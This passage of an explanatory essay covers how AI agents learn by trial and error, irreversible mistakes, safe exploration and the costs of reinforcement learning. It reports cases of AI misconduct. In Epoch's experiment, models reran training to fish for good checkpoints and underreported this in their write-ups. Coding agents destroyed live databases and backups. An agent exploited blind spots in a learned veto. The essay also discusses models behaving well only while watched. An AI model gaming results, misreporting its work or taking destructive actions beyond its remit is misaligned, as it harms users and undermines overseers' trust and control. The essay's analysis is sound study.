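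Even the causes in the table are partly guesses, because a bad result doesn't show what the agent expected. If Claudius thought it would make money on the tungsten cubes, it predicted badly. If it knew it would lose money and sold them anyway, better prediction would not have helped. Some language models in the last section similarly identified a flaw in a task and went ahead regardless. A trial could separate these cases by having the agent write down, before each order or discount, how much it expects to sell and at what profit. Comparing those figures with actual sales and profit would directly measure how well it predicted the results of the actions it took.

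## How many attempts does learning from results take, and what do they cost?

An agent that can't predict what its actions will lead to can still try them and repeat whatever works. An agent running a shop, for example, can put candles in the window for a week to see whether they sell. It doesn't need to know why they sell, and it avoids most of the problems of prediction because the result depends on the real street, including any facts a world model might leave out. The total cost is the number of attempts multiplied by the cost of each one.

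Suppose a task consists of ten yes-or-no choices, only one combination works, and the agent learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. There are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations, so an agent that guesses at random needs 1,024 runs on average. At a minute per run this takes 17 hours, and at a day per run it takes 2.8 years. With twenty choices it takes about two years at a minute per run, or 2,900 years at a day per run. An agent that remembers which combinations have failed still needs about half as many runs.

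Better feedback greatly reduces the number of attempts an agent needs. If somebody tells the agent after its first run which of the ten choices were right, it will succeed on its second.

We can measure how much a result tells the agent. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At *p* = 1/2 this is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no result can carry. At *p* = 1/1,024 it is about 0.011 bits, because the agent was almost certain to fail and learns very little when it does. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also learns little from a typical run (0.08 bits). This is one reason why it takes so long to remove the last rare failures from a system that mostly works.

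Trainers therefore try to keep the success rate near the middle. AlphaZero's self-play did this automatically, since an opponent of equal strength wins about as often as it loses. In the ten-choice task, a trainer could make the first nine choices correctly and leave only the last one to the agent, which would need at most two runs to get it right. The trainer would then leave it the last two choices, then the last three, and so on. The agent would learn the whole task in at most 20 runs instead of about 1,000. But the trainer has to know the answer already and be able to start a run partway through.

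### Credit assignment

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on gwern.net, imagines running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That single bit of feedback has to guide millions or billions of decisions about whom to hire, what to advertise and where to rent. If the company fails, nobody can tell whether the cause was the accountant, the research budget or a war abroad. Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

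The more decisions a company makes, the longer it takes to learn the effect of any one of them from total profit. Suppose a smaller company makes 100 decisions a year between two options, one of which adds $1 million to profit while the other subtracts $1 million. It makes every decision by coin toss and sees only the total. Choosing the right option instead of the wrong one on a particular decision improves the total by $2 million, but the other 99 decisions typically move it up or down by about $10 million. To measure the effect of one decision to within about $1 million, the company needs about 400 years of results, or about 40,000 years if it makes 10,000 decisions a year.

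Still, 400 years is far fewer than the $2^{100}$ possible combinations of decisions. The same 400 years provide evidence about every decision at once, because the effects add up and a slightly better set of decisions earns slightly more. In the ten-choice task, by contrast, one wrong choice ruins the run, so an agent with nine right choices gets the same result as an agent with none.

The simplest reinforcement learning methods work much like this company. They make every action in a successful run more likely, including the bad ones, and rely on the errors averaging out over many runs. A common improvement is to learn to estimate the final result from each point in the run. If a chess program's estimated chance of winning drops from 60% to 30% after a move, training discourages that move more than the others. The program then has feedback after every move, but it needs many earlier games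 to learn to estimate well.

Theorists have proved limits on how few observations can be enough. The number that a learner needs is its sample complexity. In a standard result from 2013, Azar, Munos and Kappen considered environments with *S* states, *A* actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor *γ*. To estimate the value of every action to within *ε*, any learner needs, in the worst case, at least about

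$$N \approx \frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

observed steps, leaving out a constant and a logarithm. This holds even if the learner can start in any state it likes. The quantity 1/(1 − *γ*) acts as the horizon, so the number of observations grows with the cube of the horizon.

The cube comes from cases like the machine in the earlier discussion of accumulating errors, which earns 1 per step until it breaks down. If it keeps running with probability *p* at each step, its value is 1/(1 − *γp*). When *γ* and *p* are both 0.9, an error of 0.04 in *p* changes the value by about 1, and estimating *p* that precisely takes about *p*(1 − *p*)/0.04² ≈ 56 observations. When both are 0.99, the value is about 50, and an error of 0.0004 in *p* is enough to change it by about 1, so the same formula gives about 62,000 observations. Increasing the horizon tenfold, from 10 to 100 steps, therefore increases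 the number of observations about a thousandfold.

Part of that increase comes from allowing the same error of 1 in both cases, which is stricter for the longer horizon because its values go up to 100 rather than 10. If we allow the same percentage error instead, the longer horizon needs only about ten times as many observations.

The factor *SA* matters more in practice. It appears because, in the worst case, nothing the agent learns in one state helps it in any other. In most real environments, learning does carry over between states, just as someone who has fallen into one hole learns to avoid others. The bound describes how much trial and error is needed when states have no such similarity, so it can't be used to predict how many runs a particular system will need.

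### From years of play to hours

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen image and the score. It practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days, while DeepMind's human tester practised for about two hours. People learn these games quickly partly because they already know that ladders are for climbing and that keys open doors. Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this in 2018 by redrawing a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise its objects. The average time to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty.

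OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, had played about 45,000 years of games against itself. OpenAI fit these games into ten months by running many copies of the game at once.

A real robot hand wears out and can't move a thousand times faster than normal, so OpenAI trained Dactyl, a robot hand that turns a block to show a chosen side, entirely in simulation. It collected about 100 years of simulated practice in 50 hours. No simulator gets friction and weight exactly right, so OpenAI varied these and many other properties at random from run to run. A policy that worked under all the variations had a good chance of working in reality too. On the real hand, the policy typically completed 13 turns in a row before the hand dropped the block or got stuck, whereas a policy trained without the variations typically completed none. The variations required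 much more practice, since learning the task in simulation without them took only about three simulated years. When OpenAI moved on to a Rubik's cube in 2019, training took 13,000 simulated years, and the hand still completed only 20% of the hardest scrambles.

Later systems needed far fewer runs because they learned a world model from the runs they had. EfficientZero (2021), a descendant of MuZero, played each Atari game for two hours, about as long as the human tester. It performed roughly as well as DQN had with 500 times more data, and beat the tester's score in the typical game. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, did better on average, but struggled with games where the player must explore for a long time before scoring.

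DreamerV3 (2023) trains its policy on imagined runs inside its world model, rather than searching ahead before each move. Collecting diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of actions in the right order, and DreamerV3 was the first program to do it without any human examples. Dreamer 4 (2025) collected diamonds without ever practising in the game, although it seldom succeeded. It could skip practice because it had learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing.

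The same approach has made it practical to train some robots in the real world. In 2016, researchers at Google needed two months, up to 14 robot arms and 800,000 attempts to teach the arms to grasp objects. In 2022, a project called DayDreamer used a version of Dreamer to train a four-legged robot that started on its back. The robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk in an hour, and to withstand pushes in another ten minutes. A robot like this can fall over hundreds of times without much harm, whereas a single car crash can do serious harm.

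These systems save runs by doing more computation with each one, which is usually worthwhile when runs are expensive. But imagined runs contain the world model's errors, and training will reinforce behavior that exploits an error if it raises the score. If a simulator sometimes lets a robot's fingers pass through a cup, for example, the robot may learn a grip that depends on this. An agent trained on simulated experience therefore still needs some real runs, to correct the model and to check what it has learned. Waymo uses both real and simulated driving for its self-driving cars, which have driven nearly 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver and billions more in simulation.

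### Language-model agents

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. AI companies then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that, for the same amount of computation, a model can learn far less from this reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

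Ord's argument is based on how many bits of information a model gets from each token. A model chooses from roughly 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so learning which one comes next gives it at most about 16 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can guess most of the text, and a token gives it perhaps 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it learns whether its answer was right, and that result gives it at most 1 bit. An agent working on a task that would take a person an hour and a half may write a million tokens before it gets that one bit. On these figures, pretraining provides about three million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on such a task.

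Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, points out that most results carry less than one bit of information. An untrained model guessing a word from 100,000 possibilities would gain 16.6 bits from seeing the right word, but only about 0.0002 bits on average from learning whether its guess was right. A model must already succeed fairly often before reinforcement learning is useful, so companies first train it on examples of people doing similar work. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring guides, and that a model then makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task.

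Reinforcement learning has nevertheless improved language models a great deal, and quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that performance often improves strongly within ten training steps, each based on a batch of runs. Its explanation, which it calls speculative, is that most of the many bits supplied by pretraining concern the exact wording of some text, which hardly matters for doing a task, while the single bit at the end of a run concerns exactly what the trainer wants. As evidence, the essay points out that training a model to predict every token of its own successful runs uses far more bits from similar data than reinforcement learning does, but works less well.

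The ten-choice task shows how both sides can be right. A model that already makes nine of the ten choices correctly has a 50% chance of success and needs at most two runs to fix the tenth. A model that knows nothing needs about 1,000. Both get the same kind of feedback, but pretraining has already taught the first model nine of the choices. DQN knew nothing when it started on Atari, which helps to explain why it needed 38 days. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that reinforcement learning could never teach a model language from scratch, and Ord had acknowledged that some bits may be more valuable than others and that graded scores could supply more of them. The remaining question is how much a model can improve on its starting point with so few bits. Ord expects it to improve greatly at the tasks it trains on and much less at everything else.

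Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also uses published results from OpenAI's models to estimate how much performance improves with more computation. Increasing the computation for reinforcement learning 10,000 times typically improves performance as much as giving the model 100 times more computation to think about each question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate is based on limited data, and that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling fast. The reply weakens Ord's forecast that costs will stay high, but cheaper computation doesn't increase the number of bits of information in each result.

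AI companies seldom publish what their training runs cost. Suppose one attempt at a long task generates a million tokens and costs $10. Then 1,000 attempts at that task cost $10,000, and 1,000 attempts at each of 10,000 such tasks cost $100 million. Somebody also has to build the environments, each with a task, the tools to do it and a way to check the result. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the companies that sell environments and expert examples earn billions of dollars a year.

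Patel also gives the best reason why these sums may not matter much. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model needs to learn only once, and the company can then use it in billions of conversations. The company can therefore afford expensive learning for common tasks, though much less so for an agent that has to learn the habits of one shop's customers, because nobody else will use what it learns.

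Training on long tasks also takes time, which more money can't always reduce. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that a model training on projects that each last a month would get only one bit of feedback a month. A company could run 1,000 such projects at once and get 1,000 results in a month, but each training step needs new runs by the improved model, so even ten steps would take ten months.

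Simulated experience could speed up learning from results, though some tasks don't need it. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, so running it is faster and more accurate than having a model predict the result. Simulation would be most valuable for tasks like running a shop, where real attempts take weeks and involve other people. But the results of such tasks are also the hardest to predict, so an agent could practise a thousand times on simulated customers and learn mainly what the simulator's designers believed about customers.

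### When a run is an experiment

Scientists also try things and see what happens. AI research is a convenient field for testing whether agents can do the same, because its experiments need only computers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new training technique for language models. Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each agent had no internet access and 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for such training.

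Neither model came close to matching the human technique's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of it, but its method also slowed training. At equal training time, and counting only the legitimate part of the method, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good scores. In its reasoning, Fable 5 said this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The best of ten random scores is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so keeping the best run raises the reported score even if the model hasn't improved. A planner tends to overrate the plan it picks for the same reason. The extra runs took as much compute as real experiments but made the reported results less reliable. Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up,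 and Sol didn't mention them.

A shortage of ideas explains only part of the failure. Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial version of the published technique. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique but gave up after several experiments went badly. A few bad results can mean that the idea is wrong, the program has a bug, or the settings need adjusting. Finding the cause is credit assignment again, and the agent has to do it before it uses more of its budget on compute-heavy runs. The experiment covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

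Other tests show roughly how much computing and labor such experiments take. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested 18 models on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Each attempt had eight GPUs for up to eight days, or as much as 1,536 GPU-hours. For a similar contest, METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. These contests use small models because experiments on them are quick. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it there costs far more.

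In most sciences, a run involves more than computation. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026, *AI in Science*) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. Nearly half of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing (Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Hall (2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*) reports that AI helps less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

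Suppose a team takes two weeks to develop a hypothesis and eight weeks to test it. If AI reduces the two weeks to nothing, the team finishes a project in eight weeks instead of ten, which is only 25% faster. It can also produce many more hypotheses than it can test. The survey relies on scientists' reports about their own work, so it can't show how much of the backlog AI caused. But the pattern is what one would expect if ideas have become much easier to produce but no easier to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

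Better prediction would reduce the number of experiments needed, even if it isn't good enough to replace them. If one hypothesis in 100 is correct, a team that tests them at random runs about 100 experiments for each success. A model that picks out a group in which one in ten is correct cuts this to about ten, which saves 90% of the cost.

### Do evolution and training get consequences for free?

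In 2023 DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that a planner has to compute the consequences of a design, while evolution and machine-learning training get the real consequences without this computation. If birds with slightly longer beaks raise more chicks, natural selection can favor the longer beak without any model of seeds, weather or rival birds. A planner choosing the beak in advance would need to predict how all of these affect the number of chicks.

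This is a good explanation of why selecting by results works in environments that nobody can predict. Nobody has to calculate the consequences, but each result takes a lifetime in evolution and a run in training. If the training takes place in a simulator, the simulator does have to compute the consequences, and they are only as realistic as the simulator. Selection also takes account only of what happens before the policy is judged. If scoring stops at the end of the game, a policy that wins and then breaks the controller still gets the full score.

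*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that successful systems often combine planning from models with selection by results. A company plans its deliveries with detailed models, which learn quickly but may be wrong about what matters. Bankruptcy is a slow and wasteful test, but it doesn't depend on the company's models being right, and over time it removes firms whose models were badly wrong. In the same way, evolution produced brains that can plan, then kept the ones whose plans led to surviving children.

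Commenters under DragonGod's post argued about how many bits evolution selects per generation. If half of young animals survive to breed, survival selects at most 1 bit per animal. If one in a million survives, as with some fish, the limit is about 20 bits, but most of those deaths are bad luck and carry no information about the genes. At 1 bit per generation, a species with a new generation every 25 years would accumulate 40,000 bits, or about 5 kilobytes, in a million years.

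A whole population can do better than that. The physicist David MacKay calculated in 2003 that a population that varies only through mutation gains about one bit per generation, while one that reproduces sexually can gain on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits, where *G* is the size of the genome, or around 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million units. Sex combines each gene with a different set of other genes in every generation, so a good gene does better on average across those combinations. In the same way, 400 years of results were enough to judge all 100 of the company's decisions at once. MacKay's model assumes that the effects of genes add up. Where a benefit depends on an exact combination, as in the ten-choice task, mixing genes can also break up a combination that works.

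## What if an attempt cannot be undone?

A robot that falls over while learning to walk can get up and try again, but not if it walks off a cliff. Researchers call a state a trap if no later action can restore what was lost. An agent that learns only by trial and error has to enter a trap to discover it, for example by crashing a car or deleting the only copy of a file.

Most mathematical guarantees about learning apply only to environments without traps, which are states the agent cannot recover from. They assume either that somebody resets the environment regularly or that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. Under either assumption, the agent can safely try everything because it can recover from any mistake. According to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), most physical systems are not ergodic and would break before an agent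 had explored much.

Small risks add up over many actions. If every exploratory action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the agent, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the chance of ruin is 63%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk per action would have to be about 1 in 100,000. The agent can't measure a risk that small by trial and error, because the first failure would ruin it.

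An agent that keeps exploring at a constant risk of ruin is certain to be ruined eventually. It has a chance of surviving forever only if the risk falls fast enough. For example, if the first action has a 1 in 4 chance of ruin, the next 1 in 9, then 1 in 16 and so on, that chance is 50%.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no information about which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

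### Agents that must try everything

Perhaps an agent could aim lower, and only try to act well in the long run. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this aim is dangerous. They call a policy *π* (strongly) asymptotically optimal if

$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to time *t*, $V^{\pi}$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on, and $V^{*}$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The values are scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward forever. This is a lenient standard. An agent that is stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as anyone could in that trap.

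The proof assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the value close to 1. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent keeps passing a red lever.

1. Assume that the agent pulls the lever only a limited number of times, say five, and never again.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth pull, after which every reward is the maximum forever. A computer could calculate this environment's probabilities too, so the agent has to become nearly optimal there as well.
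3. Until the sixth pull, the agent observes the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes that pull.
4. In the imagined environment, pulling the lever has a value of 1. The agent's own value stays below 1 by a gap that never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all.
5. The agent must therefore pull the lever infinitely often. The same goes for any series of actions that a program could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.
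6. If one of these series destroys the agent with a probability of at least *ε* each time, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero.

So the agent will almost surely be destroyed, unless it eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call losing those opportunities incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself. The word fits less well when an agent removes a single danger. If it fences off a cliff so that it can't fall, most people would call that a precaution.

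One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely but could not settle the question without jumping, which an asymptotically optimal agent would have to do.

The theorem gives no date for the agent's destruction, which could be billions of years away. It also applies only to agents that must become optimal in every computable environment, and an agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs doesn't have to. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that it will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing,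 its estimate of the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again and may miss a better reward.

AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, can stop exploring in the same way, but that doesn't make it safe. If its beliefs give it no reason to expect a trap, it may enter one while pursuing reward.

### Deferring to a mentor

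Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it does what it expects to bring the most reward. If its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, the chance of handing over control falls to zero, and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

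The researchers tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid with walls, rewards and traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps to the mentor and collected more reward than the mentor or any of the other three agents.

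Mentee has a weaker guarantee and may never do better than its mentor, who must be someone who avoids the traps. It can still enter a trap when it acts on its own if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to address this problem with an agent that plans for the worst. Suppose the agent gives three world models probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. If it is "95% pessimistic", it considers only the most probable models needed to exceed 95% in total, here the first two, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It would therefore choose a familiar action worth 0.5 in both models over a new one worth 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, even though the new action's expected value is over 0.8. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never be the first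 to cause a given event, even if its designers can't define that event. But in general nobody can compute what this agent would do, so a real system would have to approximate it.

A mentor's time is limited, so it matters how often the agent has to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in the worst case an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid this if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, and if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also collect reward. Leaving out constants, its guarantee allows the number of questions over *T* steps to grow as

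$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. With ten features, it would take $10^{44}$ steps for the rate to fall to 1%. These are upper limits, and examples from the mentor before the start could reduce them a lot. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an unsolved problem.

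### Learning with fewer resets

Engineers have also tried to make agents undo their own actions. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, one to do a task and one to return to the start. Before each action, the return policy estimates its chance of getting back afterwards, and if that chance is too low, it blocks the action and takes over. On a simulated task where a robot could push a puck out of its own reach, this method needed half as many manual resets as standard training to reach the same performance. For a simulated running robot that could jump off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many, and the robot ended up performing better. The estimates come from experience, though, so early in training the agent can still take actions it can't undo.

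Physical robots have since used this kind of learning to walk, insert cables and handle objects, according to *ReBound* (2026). Larger models still depend heavily on resets. In *CRONOS* (2026), Wu, Fang and colleagues trained two robot-control models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, on simulated tasks such as putting an object on a plate. Both models had already learned from human demonstrations. The table gives their success rates after further training with different numbers of resets.

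| Somebody resets the scene | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Before every task | 65% | 65% |
| Every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| Every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

With few resets, objects gradually drifted out of the robot's reach until it could no longer succeed at anything, so it learned nothing from its attempts. Training SpatialVLA to put objects back didn't help, because that was as hard to learn as the original tasks. Resetting the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or was out of reach did work. Combined with returning the arm to its usual position between tasks, it raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64%. In a real laboratory, a person would probably have to do those resets. Models trained with a reset every four tasks did cope better with unfamiliar layouts, because they had practised in untidy scenes.

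Coding agents can do some of this work. In *ENPIRE* (2026), they wrote the programs that reset a real robot's workspace. One program has the robot pull a graphics card out of its slot and set it aside so that the robot can practise inserting it again, which works as long as the card is intact.

### Human vetoes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play an Atari game for about four and a half hours and block every action that would have caused a "catastrophe", such as shooting its own defences in Space Invaders. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's vetoes and took over the blocking. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the catastrophe rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

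An earlier veto network for Road Runner failed because training an agent against a veto is also a search for the veto's weak points. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, and after 16 million frames it found a corner of the screen where the network didn't recognise the danger.

Penalizing catastrophes without blocking the actions that cause them worked worse. In Pong, an agent that lost many points for each catastrophe never stopped causing them, because later learning overwrote what it had learned about the penalty.

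Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour required by multiplying the time per decision by the number of catastrophes needed to train the network and the number of observations per catastrophe. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 120 × 166, or a little over four hours. The total was this low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes constantly. An agent that attempted one in every 100,000 observations would have needed 110 days of supervision, so training a reliable veto takes more human time when the agent is safer.

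### Backups and deleted data

Software companies can try a change more than once because they keep backups, work on test copies and release changes in stages. A company with a million users might give a new version to 10,000 of them first. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 will show up about ten times, and the company can withdraw the version. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of going unnoticed at this stage.

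Some AI agents can go back too. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. But a program can only partly reverse an agent's effects on the world, according to *Revisable by Design* (2026), even though it can always cut the agent's own record back to an earlier point. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to go back, and even fewer included a way to undo outside effects, such as a payment.

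In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database. Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") reports that the agent had mistaken the live system for the test one. It therefore expected to lose only test data. Backups restored part of the lost data. In another case, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*).

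Both agents apparently knew what a delete command does, but they were wrong about what they were deleting. Even a small doubt should have made them check. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a database is the test copy. Deleting it without checking saves ten minutes, but deleting the live one would lose 1,000 hours of work. The expected gain is about ten minutes, and the expected loss is ten hours.

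A backup is also useless if the agent can delete it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a less reliable source, reports that the agent had come across an access key in the company's code and that it also deleted the backups. Keeping backups where the agent has no access would prevent this, and it doesn't require the agent to predict anything. We can't tell from these reports how often agents make such mistakes, because deletions that go well don't get reported.

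### Decisions that happen only once

People sometimes get a decision right even when they can't try it on a copy first or restore a backup afterward. The James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold in space, where nobody could repair it, and NASA counted 344 parts or steps whose failure could have ended the mission. After years of testing on the ground, the telescope worked the first time. The tests were informative because hinges and motors follow the same physics on the ground as in space, and engineers could reproduce the cold and the vacuum.

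Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argues that very capable AI is a much worse case. Researchers normally learn from failure. For decades, for example, they built neural networks with a complicated component before finding that a much simpler one worked better. But if a system is capable enough to kill everyone and its designers fail to make it pursue what they intend, nobody is left to learn from the failure. Designers therefore have to solve this problem, called alignment, on what he calls the "first critical try". He thinks people could solve it with a century of unlimited retries.

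In this view, experiments on weaker systems don't solve the problem, because methods that work on them may fail on stronger ones. A weak system may behave well partly because people would catch or stop it if it didn't. *On AGI Ruin*, which summarises Yudkowsky's case, adds that there is little time to experiment, since several other groups would be able to build a powerful system within two years of the first.

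The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that people themselves only have to align a system about as capable as they are, not a vastly superhuman one. That system's first job might be to build a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust, and each generation would then be a trial for the next. At first, the system would face much the same problem that people had just solved.

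This reply weakens the claim that earlier trials are uninformative, because a method that worked on one system is fairly likely to work on another that differs only a little. But however small the steps between systems are, one system will be the first that could do irreparable harm if it tried, and its situation will be new in that respect. Researchers can imitate this situation by giving a weaker model a fake opportunity to do harm, though a capable model may recognise the test.

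The chain also depends on people noticing failures. Suppose each of 20 generations has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw. If nobody detects these flaws, the chance of getting through all 20 generations without one is only about 36%. If people detect nine out of ten and can go back to the previous generation each time, the chance rises to about 90%. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a system's flaws would become visible while people could still replace it.

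## How can a machine be told which outcomes are good?

Even an agent that could predict every result, and never did anything it couldn't undo, would need to know which results are good. In the expected-utility formula, *U* gives the value of each result. A designer can write *U* as a general formula, write a score by hand for one task, train a reward function on people's judgements, or have a program check the results. All four methods work up to a point, but they usually go wrong when the agent finds a way to score well that the designer hadn't thought of.

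### Adding up pleasure

In 2004 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen wrote Jeremy, a program that calculates which action is morally best. It is the earliest project on the Andersons' website, Machine Ethics. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham, a philosopher who judged actions by the pleasure and pain they cause. For each action, the user lists the people affected. For each person, the user then enters the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from −2 to 2, the number of days it lasts, and its probability. Jeremy recommends the action with the highest total:

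$$\text{total} = \sum_{\text{people}} \text{intensity} \times \text{duration} \times \text{probability}$$

Suppose four students are choosing between a party and a film. The film is certain to give each of them a pleasure of 1 for one day, which makes 4 in total. The party has a 90% chance of giving each of them 2 for one day, which makes 4 × 2 × 1 × 0.9 = 7.2. But the party also has an 80% chance of keeping three neighbours awake (−2 each for one day) and a 90% chance of leaving the students tired the next day (−1 each). There is also a 5% chance that two of the students become close friends, which would give each of them 1 a day for 60 days.

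| People counted | Time counted | Party | Film | Jeremy's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | The evening | 7.2 | 4 | Party |
| Students and neighbours | The evening | 2.4 | 4 | Film |
| Students | Until the next day | 3.6 | 4 | Film |
| Students and neighbours | Two months | 4.8 | 4 | Party |

All four rows use the same facts, and the formula doesn't determine which row is right. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, list both problems among the known difficulties of programming consequentialist ethics, along with how to measure pleasure at all. They add that maximising a total can be unfair to a few people. If an action gives 100 people a pleasure of 1 for one day and one person a displeasure of −2 for 40 days, the total is 100 − 80 = 20, so Jeremy prefers it to doing nothing.

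Jeremy's user has to supply every prediction and every value before the program can start, and this is harder than the arithmetic the program then does. The Andersons rightly argued that a machine would make fewer arithmetic mistakes than a person and wouldn't favour its friends.

### Scores written by hand

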